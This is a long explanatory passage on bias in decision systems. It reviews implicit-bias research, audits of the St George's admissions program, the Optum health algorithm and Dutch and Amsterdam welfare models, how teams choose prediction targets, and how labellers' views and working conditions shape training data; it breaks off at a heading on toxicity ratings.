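The two sides haven't settled why places differ. Connor and Evers removed extreme scorers from the data and found that campus averages became less stable, which they took as evidence that the stability came from individuals. Payne and colleagues answer that a student may score high every time because she walks past a Confederate monument on her way to class. A campus could also have a high average because it admits students who already hold strong associations. Researchers can't separate these explanations using campus averages, but they might be able to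 by following students who change campus.

The theory describes one way institutional bias could produce implicit bias. US counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860 tend to have higher average implicit bias today. The correlation is 0.37 for counties and 0.64 for states, according to *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, slides that Payne presented at the National Academies. Present-day segregation, poverty and lack of social mobility statistically account for part of this correlation. The proposed explanation is that old laws shaped who lives where and who is poor, and that people absorb associations from what they see around them. An office where all the managers are men and all the cleaners are women might affect its recruiters in a similar way.

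Payne concludes in his slides that interventions "should change situations not people". Historical correlations can't support that conclusion, since counties that relied on slavery differ from others in many ways. Such research also may not need the IAT, because average IAT scores in the weekday data correlated at 0.86 with people's average stated preferences. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht describes a review that rejects the claim that only implicit measures can detect community-level prejudice.

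### Whether the bias is unconscious

People can predict their own implicit bias test results, so the bias is not completely hidden from them. In a study by Hahn and co-authors, participants predicted their IAT scores before taking the tests, and *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (2019) puts the correlation between prediction and result at about 0.60 to 0.70. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* found that people could also predict their scores for gender stereotypes.

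Answers to ordinary questions about attitudes correlate much less with IAT scores. Oswald and colleagues put that correlation at 0.14 for race, and cite 0.27 from more than 700,000 website visitors. This is probably because the questions differ. Someone may notice a moment of unease, expect it to affect her score, and still sincerely report no preference because she rejects the reaction.

*Awareness and Calibration* measured whether each person's predictions rose and fell with their own scores across several tests. For baked goods, the average correlation was 0.41. Some of this accuracy may come simply from knowing what most people like.

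The philosopher Jules Holroyd raises another doubt, that people may infer their attitudes from their own behaviour rather than have inner access to them. *A Patchier Picture Still* answers that Hahn's participants made their predictions before there was any test behaviour to observe, though they had already had years to observe their own behaviour elsewhere.

Defenders of the test now make a more cautious claim. Morehouse and Banaji, in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, describe biases that operate "without full conscious awareness or conscious control". Some critics would drop the idea of unawareness altogether. *Pressured to be proud?* (2025) quotes the psychologists Gawronski and Corneille as finding no empirical evidence that implicit measures capture attitudes people are unaware of. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) goes further and argues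 that a statistical model with a single attitude often fits the data as well as one with separate implicit and explicit attitudes.

*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the test itself. If people's predictions agree with their scores on the IAT, a timed sorting task, even though the two methods are prone to very different errors, the task is probably measuring something real. But the prediction studies test only whether people know about their reactions, not whether they notice those reactions affecting a decision. A recruiter could predict her IAT score correctly and still not notice that the same reaction had led her to mark an applicant down.

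## What audits and inquiries found in systems in use

Records of an employer's past decisions can provide evidence of whether it treats applicants fairly, which a recruiter's score on a bias test can't. An audit examines such records, or the system that produced the decisions, for gaps between groups. An inquiry also gathers documents and testimony about how the gaps arose. Four of the best-known cases involve a London medical school, an American health-care company, the Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam. They became well known because somebody found a problem, so they can't show how common such problems are.

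### A medical school copies its selectors

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer, so most of the selection happened at the first reading. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and then wrote a program to do the same. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than a group of tired assessors.

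Franglen wrote the program's rules and adjusted them until the results matched the selectors' decisions, whereas a machine-learning model finds its own patterns. By 1979 the program's decisions matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. This meant only that the program would repeat whatever the selectors had been doing, but the school took it as evidence that the program could replace them. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

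The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. It marked down women and anyone it classed as "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, found that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*).

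Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In his blog post *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he recalls passing an open office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the Commission's inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

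Some people at the school had known for years. Evans had raised the matter in 1984, and Collier cites an internal memo in which his line manager told him to keep it confidential. Staff who reviewed the program also noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, which were discriminatory because they came from past admissions data. Franglen assured the staff that the rules came from this data and would make only a marginal difference.

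Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission. Lowry and Macpherson wrote in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination but chose not to serve it with a formal notice. The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected. On 29 February 1988, four days after the Commission published its report, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988).

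Counting students would not have exposed the discrimination at St George's. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out*, in Times Higher Education, uses the case to warn against judging a school's fairness by the makeup of its student body. A school can discriminate and still admit more minority students than its rivals if more of them apply or if the rivals discriminate more. It was impossible to check whether this had happened at St George's because nobody had recorded applicants' race. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the national application form.

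It also recommended training everyone involved in selection to be aware of the risk of discrimination. Ten years later, Russell and Laurance (1998) reported in the *Independent* on a study of 12,000 applications, which found that 18 of 27 medical schools had disadvantaged applicants from ethnic minorities. This is weak evidence about whether the training worked, since nobody knows how many schools provided it or what the figure would have been without it.

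### A health-care algorithm predicts the wrong thing

US health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra nurses and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from insurance claims, and race was not among its inputs. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms of this kind by how accurately they did it.

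The team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme whose scores were in the top 3%, and it asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

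If the team had checked the predictions only against costs, it would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. This is the same gap between need and spending as in the earlier clinic calculation, but measured in real patients.

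Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
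| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for 41% more of the chronic illness. The fairer target was therefore also more useful for a programme meant to help sick people, though it would have been less useful for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients.

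A much larger figure from the same study is often quoted and easily misread. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase comes from a simulation, not from giving the algorithm a new target. The study's researchers started with the patients the original algorithm selected, then replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the conditions patients actually turned out to have, which no model would know in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore indicates how much bias there was to remove, while the table better indicates what a practical change could achieve.

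Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost target with a mixture of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the way the model learned, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

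New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, on the day the study appeared in print. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*) and told the company to either prove that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, which was true but didn't address the regulators' question about illness.

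### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, paid it in advance based on what parents declared. The office couldn't review every claim by hand, so it used a risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes staff would examine. It also used the model for rent benefit.

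One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The office had a legitimate reason to record this, because other nationals must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. Using it to predict who would make a false or mistaken claim is much harder to justify. Two applicants with the same income, hours and childcare provider could get different scores because only one of them was Dutch.

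The government later told parliament that nationality had also entered the model through another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get this number as babies, while immigrants get it when they register, so a 35-year-old with a three-year-old number probably came from abroad. The government's earlier letters about the model had not explicitly discussed this indicator. An auditor who only looked for the word "nationality" in the list of inputs would have missed it.

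Complaints from childcare providers drew attention to the office's use of nationality data. In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. A day-care centre in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost the allowance. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the complaints, and the national privacy regulator investigated.

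In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (2020) separately examined how the office stored nationality data, used it in the risk model and used it in investigations of organised fraud. Members of parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2020) summarised the outcome as three breaches of data protection law, two of them discriminatory, including the use in the risk model. The junior minister responsible (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) accepted the conclusions and told parliament of the regulator's decision to impose a fine, which came to €2.75 million.

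The office had stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff who handled the model's selections to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because of discrimination. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with European data protection law. Eight months later, in March 2021, they formally adopted the privacy assessment that the law required.

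The model caused only part of the wider scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had treated parents as fraudsters and often reclaimed the entire allowance over small errors. The government resigned the following month. The Almere figure can't measure the model's effect, because the office also used nationality in its separate fraud investigations. The repayment rule made any bias in selection far more harmful. If a review had led only to a request for a missing receipt, the higher score for foreign applicants would still have been unfair, but it would have ruined far fewer families.

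### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about cases like this one when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. In a joint investigation published in June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw found that the city had followed the emerging advice on responsible AI and had spent a lot of time and money doing so. They used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

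The City of Amsterdam had also described Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. The model learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. An employee of the enforcement department then examined the applications it flagged. In the register, the city listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach and cited its own bias analysis, which covered characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality and gave good results on almost all of them.

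The city reached those results only after correcting the first version, which had produced biased results in testing. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others while the model learned. For example, they could give extra weight to past investigations of migrants that had found nothing wrong. When the city tried the revised model on live applications, some bias remained, including bias against women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, this is why the city eventually scrapped the system. The reporters add that Smart Check was also ineffective.

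The bias may also have changed direction. In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the investigation, Mark van Rijmenam says the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. Such a reversal is quite possible, because developers choose the weights that balance the errors in one set of old cases, and new applicants may differ from the people in those cases.

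Amsterdam's awareness of bias did not produce a fair model, but it led officials to measure the bias, run a limited pilot and stop when the results were poor. St George's, by contrast, used its program for four years and told the administrator who objected to keep quiet. Ending Smart Check did not make welfare checks fair. Employees still decide whom to investigate, and their judgements are harder to inspect than a model with 15 inputs.

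### Whether base rates explain the gaps

People often respond to findings like these by arguing that the groups really differ, so an accurate system will treat them differently on average. They attribute the gap to base rates (how common the outcome is in each group) or faulty data rather than anyone's bias.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) re-examines the classic example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Of 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, the university admitted a smaller share of the women. When statisticians compared men and women who had applied to the same departments, the remaining bias was against men. To illustrate, suppose one department admits 60% of both men and women, and another admits 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other department,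 the university will admit 52 men and 28 women, even though neither department treats women worse. The university's overall admission rates would fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

An auditor has to compare people who are similar in the relevant way, but it isn't always obvious which way is relevant. The health-care algorithm looks fair if we compare Black and White patients with the same future costs, but it's plainly biased if we compare those who are equally ill. The right comparison depends on the programme's purpose, which statistics can't settle. This programme was meant for people with complex health needs, so the right comparison is between patients who are equally ill.

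*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a simulation of college admissions based on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers. Results at school and later at college differed on average by race, so a college that admitted students strictly by predicted grades would admit Black and White applicants at different rates, even if the predictions were perfect. But part of the gap in the simulation came from a well-meant decision to leave race out of the model. Test scores and other school results predicted college success differently for Black and White students, so a model that ignored race ranked Black applicants wrongly. With a model that used race, the college could admit substantially more Black applicants without lowering the average grade.

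The reply fails for St George's, where the program deducted points for a foreign name whatever the applicant's academic record. One excuse was that some overseas doctors speak poor English. Lowry and Macpherson called this a valid point in general, but noted that these candidates had applied through the ordinary British system and would all have spoken English well.

In the health-care case, Black patients had a higher base rate of illness, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a system that followed true need would have favoured them more. It's correct to blame the data, but the cost records reflect unequal access to care, so this explains how the bias arose without making the result any less biased.

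The reply is harder to assess for the Dutch and Amsterdam models. Applicants who struggle with official Dutch may really make more mistakes on their forms, and a model could learn this from accurate records. It could also learn the same pattern from records in which staff had checked foreigners more thoroughly. An office would need to check a random sample of all claims in the same way to separate these explanations.

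### What an audit can trace, and where it stops

With enough access, an audit can show that a gap exists and trace it through a system. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health, so they could find the step that caused the problem and test a fix. Outsiders who see only the scores can usually document a gap but have to guess at its cause. St George's was exposed partly because Franglen had put the selectors' habits into code, including a 15-point rule that a human assessor who distrusted foreign names would not have left behind.

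None of these audits could determine whether implicit bias was responsible. The St George's program reproduced decisions in which race and sex counted against people, but openly hostile selectors could have left the same records as selectors who sincerely believed they were fair. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius leave this open, writing of "conscious or subconscious" discrimination. Collier, who worked with the selectors, says that many of the staff were racist and sexist. He may be right, but he based this on knowing his colleagues rather than on the program.

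In the health-care case, implicit bias could have entered much earlier, when doctors saw patients. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons why equally sick Black patients cost less, including transport, childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' views of their patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Bias among White doctors could explain that result, but so could greater trust in Black doctors. The audit can't show how much each cause contributed to the $1,801 gap, but changing the algorithm's target reduced the disparity without separating the causes or changing anyone's attitudes.

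The law often doesn't require an answer either, as the New York regulators' statement about intention shows. But the cause matters a good deal to an organisation choosing a remedy. A course on implicit bias might have affected how St George's selectors read application forms, if their bias was unintended. It probably wouldn't have helped an engineer notice that medical bills understate illness, unless it taught that specific problem.

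Many audits don't examine this kind of decision. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an institution has set a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. For example, an auditor who had accepted cost as the health-care algorithm's objective would have approved the algorithm.

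## How organisations decide what a model predicts

The audit of the health-care algorithm showed that predicting cost was a mistake, but not how its developers came to choose cost. Records of a finished system rarely include the meetings in which people picked its target. Researchers have to attend those meetings, or at least interview people who did, to learn what happened in them.

### How good leads became credit scores

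Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a large American e-commerce company they call DataVector. One of the researchers worked on the company's data-science team from June to November 2017, did more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes.

CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary, collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these leads to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that the dealers would keep buying them, but nobody had defined a good lead. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer stocked the right car. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.

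To do this, they needed records of dealers' past decisions. Few dealers shared theirs, since they had little to gain. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting the records, and meanwhile both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

The team settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but other companies had supplied approximate scores for about a tenth of the leads. The team hoped to train a model on that tenth to predict everyone else's scores. But the suppliers used overlapping ranges, so one might report 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was working on this problem, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that people with scores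 above 500 were much more likely to get financing. The model would now only have to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

This made the data easier to handle, but it also changed who could get a loan. Under the original plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the new plan, a woman with a score of 480 might never hear from any dealer, even one who had lent to people like her before. Passi and Barocas report that the staff were busy with overlapping ranges and the price of extra data, and never explicitly debated the ethics of either version.

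Passi and Barocas don't think the original target was obviously the fair one. A model trained on dealers' decisions would have learned the dealers' prejudices too. If a dealer had always turned away applicants from one neighbourhood, the model would have stopped sending him people from there. The credit-score version might have sent him customers he had never considered. The choice depends on whether it matters more to give each borrower the best chance of a loan or to avoid repeating dealers' past behaviour.

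Reviewing a project's goals in advance probably wouldn't have caught this. An ethics committee could object to some goals from the start. Passi and Barocas cite American colleges that use predictions to get the most out of their financial aid. Instead of giving one poor student a full $20,000 scholarship, a college can offer $5,000 discounts to four wealthier students, who each pay the remaining $15,000. Over four years this brings in $240,000. But "improve the quality of our leads" sounds harmless, and the moral question arose only after the staff had replaced quality with financing, financing with dealers' decisions, and dealers' decisions with a score of 500.

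In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, the business analyst blamed the project's difficulties on the people it covered. They had all come to CarCorp because they had trouble getting credit, and people have bad credit for many reasons that never appear in a database. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of whom to make predictions about as a separate decision from the choice of target and inputs. It also recommends checking whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. CarCorp could have asked the few dealers who shared records how often they had financed people with scores below 500. The staff would then have known whom they were about to exclude, though this wouldn't have settled which target was fairer.

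The model never worked. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and the model's accuracy in that range was at best slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data didn't help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether it helped, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

An auditor would therefore have had nothing to examine. If CarCorp had finished the model, an auditor could have found out whom the 500 cut-off excluded, but probably not that the staff had first wanted a different target and dropped it for lack of records. The fieldwork can't show how much harm such substitutions do, because this model never affected a borrower. Passi and Barocas also chose this project because the reformulation was especially visible, although they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

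### How fairness work starts and stalls

CarCorp's staff don't seem to have thought about fairness. Interviews at other companies suggest that people often get little support when they do think about it.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Teams often learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or bad press. Most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward fairness work, and many did it on their own time. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

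Motivated teams were also limited by what they knew. A developer of image-captioning software told Holstein's team that customers had complained about the product misidentifying celebrities from some countries. The developers could not easily fix this by adding photographs, because none of them knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like, though they would have recognised Beyoncé.

The survey percentages describe only the people who answered. Holstein and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and, for the interviews, also approached teams whose products had attracted bad publicity. They warn that their interviewees may be unusually motivated, in which case an ordinary team probably does less to address bias.

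Two later studies examined why fairness work stalls. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 companies, who helped design a fairness checklist. Fairness work at these companies depended largely on individuals who raised problems without being asked. One participant described being the "annoying squeaky wheel". Another recalled senior staff telling a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice for junior staff to follow.

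Participants hoped that a checklist would make fairness part of the official process. One explained that when time runs short, teams first drop whatever isn't official. A required step would also let a junior employee raise a concern without seeming to hold everyone up. Others worried that managers would tick the boxes and change nothing. The study didn't measure how the finished checklist affected products once in use, so it doesn't show who was right.

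The other study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team and then ran two 90-minute workshops, in which the team planned how to test its system separately for different demographic groups. Seven teams finished. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged everyone to continue planning in between. At the second workshop, the teams all said they had not discussed the topics since the first. This is fairly strong evidence, because people have little reason to invent such an answer.

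The teams couldn't test for every group, so they had to choose. One participant gave the example of British English speakers, a group the team could quickly improve the product for, though they were probably not the worst served. Teams also considered which failures might go viral and which markets mattered most to the business. These criteria make business sense, but they favour people who are already well served or able to draw public attention to their complaints.

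A fraud-detection team had an especially difficult argument over how to measure success. One side wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag nearly every client. The developers brought both sides together and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". Nobody at the meeting represented the people whose payments the model might wrongly flag. A more lenient model would probably have suited most of them, but only because their interests coincided with the company's.

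Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) found much the same problems when they interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. The practitioners' teams often ranked fairness below model performance, deadlines and missing features, and documented it inconsistently. Vague requirements make this worse. One sample requirement in the paper is that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", which gives a developer nothing to measure and seems to rule out looking at income. The 2018 and 2025 studies had different participants and questions, so they can't show whether practice improved in between.

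### What teams believe about diversity

Hiring people with different backgrounds might help a team notice and fix problems it would otherwise miss. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) asked 25 people about this in June and July 2024. They all worked at one software company operating in Brazil and Portugal, across four AI projects. Most gave one interview of 23 to 42 minutes, and three answered written questions instead.

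The participants credited diversity with six benefits, including earlier detection of bias, more empathy for users and fairer decisions. Some gave examples. On a project to translate sign language, having a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system. Another team added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to its dataset. If these accounts are accurate, both teams changed their products.

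Most of the other statements were beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. One participant thought an entirely white team might not notice racial bias. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare diverse teams with uniform ones or measure bias in any of the four products. A deaf colleague on the sign-language project is an expert on its users, so that example supports involving users at least as much as it supports demographic diversity in general.

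None of the 25 interviewees reported any friction, although other research has found that diversity can bring tension and communication problems. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that participants may have given socially acceptable answers, because the interviews weren't anonymous and people generally approve of reducing bias. An experiment could provide a better test by measuring whether engineers from the same group tend to make the same errors.

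### Whether "bias" blames the wrong people

Labellers have much less say than engineers over what a model learns. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue that researchers have paid too much attention to labellers' personal biases and too little to the people who instruct them. For the study, they spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients, and conducted 24 interviews there and at other firms. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

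In one project at the Sofia company, labellers marked damage on photographs of cars. The Spanish client supplied the software, the list of car parts and step-by-step written instructions. Labellers outlined each damaged area and classified the damage by type and severity. Ali, who briefed the team and checked its work, didn't know what the client wanted the labels for. When labellers disagreed, he called them into the office until they applied the instructions the same way. Some of the people Miceli and her colleagues interviewed didn't know what bias meant in this context, or thought it had nothing to do with their projects.

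The argument is that a labeller in this position has little room to bring her own views into the data. The client decides which categories exist, managers settle doubtful cases, and a worker who ignores them may lose her job. If the categories are unfair, calling the result "labeller bias" blames the person with the least control over it. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) extend this argument in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* and call for studying power instead of bias, including the labour conditions and historical inequalities behind a dataset. On this view, a bias course for Ali's team would not change the client's categories.

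Instructions don't settle every labelling decision, so labellers keep some discretion. The founder of the Sofia company held meetings to align labellers' judgements because, she said, two people can interpret the same image differently. In a project in Buenos Aires, the labellers devised the categories themselves. They had to count vehicles entering a petrol station, and argued over whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category. Miceli and colleagues present this project as an exception, and the labellers were uneasy about not knowing what the client expected.

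Discretion also varies with the task. Social stereotypes have much more room to influence whether someone labels a joke offensive than how they classify a dented door. The researchers chose companies with traditional management partly because they expected lines of authority to be easier to trace there. They might have seen less direct control on a crowdsourcing website, where people pick up small tasks from home.

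In an article for the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, Miceli and Schuessler go further and write that power differences shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities". They also write that methods for reducing labellers' bias are partially effective, so they leave some role for the individual. A few weeks of observation can't show that the effect of power differences is "much" larger. Everyone on the car project followed the same client's instructions, so there was no second set of labels to show what different instructions would have produced.

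An experiment could compare the influence of the client's instructions with that of the labellers' own discretion. Researchers would randomly assign labellers to two groups and give both the same images, but one group would use the client's categories and the other an alternative set. The difference between the groups' average labels would show how much the instructions matter. Differences within each group would show how much discretion remains, once researchers had used repeat labelling to separate them from careless mistakes. Researchers have already measured such differences between labellers working from identical instructions. If the instructions mattered far more, a company would do better to train the client's staff who write them, or to have someone else check the categories.

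## Whose judgement enters the training data

Labellers given the same instructions still disagree, and some of their disagreement depends on who they are and what they believe. Researchers can measure this by giving many people the same items to label. It's harder to tell whether the average answer is wrong, because for many of these tasks nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

### Guessing income from a face

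Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, recruited 98 labellers living in 21 countries, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups. Half of the labellers were women. Each labeller saw 14 portraits of people aged about 27 to 40 with neutral expressions, one man and one woman from each of the same seven groups. They estimated each person's income on a slider from low to high and rated how warm, competent, high-status and competitive the person seemed, which are standard scales in research on stereotypes.

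Income estimates correlated with perceived status (0.77), competence (0.54) and competitiveness (0.43), but hardly at all with warmth. The correlation with status is unsurprising, since status and income mean nearly the same thing. The correlation with competence is more worrying, because a neutral portrait gives very little evidence of how capable somebody is. These correlations don't show which judgement came first, though. A labeller might have guessed a high income from a smart collar and then assumed competence.

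The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a large effect on the income estimates. It scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 would mean that it explained all the variation not due to other factors. No ethnic group of labellers guessed detectably higher or lower overall. But the effect of a portrait's ethnicity depended partly on the labeller's ethnicity, an interaction that scored 0.14 on the same scale. The researchers chose not to analyse which groups favoured which.

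This pattern explains why a diverse pool of labellers doesn't remove a stereotype that most of them share. To take invented numbers, suppose labellers from six groups guess nine points too low for faces from the seventh group, and labellers from the seventh group guess two points too low. A pool drawn only from the first six groups will be nine points out. A perfectly balanced pool will be eight points out, because

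$$\frac{6 \times 9 + 2}{7} = 8$$

Balancing the pool of labellers stops any one group's views from dominating, which matters on a crowdsourcing website where most workers come from one or two countries. But Haliburton and colleagues expect a diverse pool to produce labels with the same biases as society at large.

Nobody knew what the people in the portraits earned, so the study can't show how wrong the estimates were. Some of the gap between groups might match real differences in average earnings. Even then, a model trained on these labels would estimate one person's income from the average for people who look like her.

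### Stereotypes in hate-speech labels

Haliburton's team didn't train a model on its labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in individual labellers, in a finished dataset and in classifiers (models that sort posts into hate speech and everything else).

In the first stage, 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for friendliness, intelligence and other traits. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, all using the same short definition of hate speech. For each extra point a labeller gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, she marked about 3% more posts about that group as hate speech. A labeller who gave a group the top rating would therefore mark about 23% more posts about it than one who gave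 it the bottom rating. Ratings of warmth made no clear difference.

Labellers seem to have been less alert to attacks on groups they considered less competent. People openly reported these stereotypes, and the researchers warn that the results don't directly show the effects of implicit bias. The researchers also chose posts that earlier labellers had disagreed about, so the effect may be weaker for obvious hate speech.

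The second stage used 27,665 Gab posts that 18 research assistants had labelled. The team had no record of the assistants' own stereotypes, so it measured stereotypes in English by calculating how closely each group's name was related to words for competence in Wikipedia articles. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores. But the majority was more likely to label these posts hate speech, the reverse of the first stage. This may be because the assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. Posts about these groups may also have been more hateful, and the study can't separate these explanations.

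Finally, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the dataset, 100 times each. All three flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. One kind flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

A post counted as harmless if most of the assistants had labelled it that way, so the classifiers were departing from their labels, not copying them. If posts that name a group often carry the hate-speech label, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate speech. The classifiers were weak, and better ones might rely less on single words. The three stages also involved different people and two different measures of stereotypes, so the study doesn't trace any labeller's views into a model.

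### Labellers' beliefs and toxicity ratings

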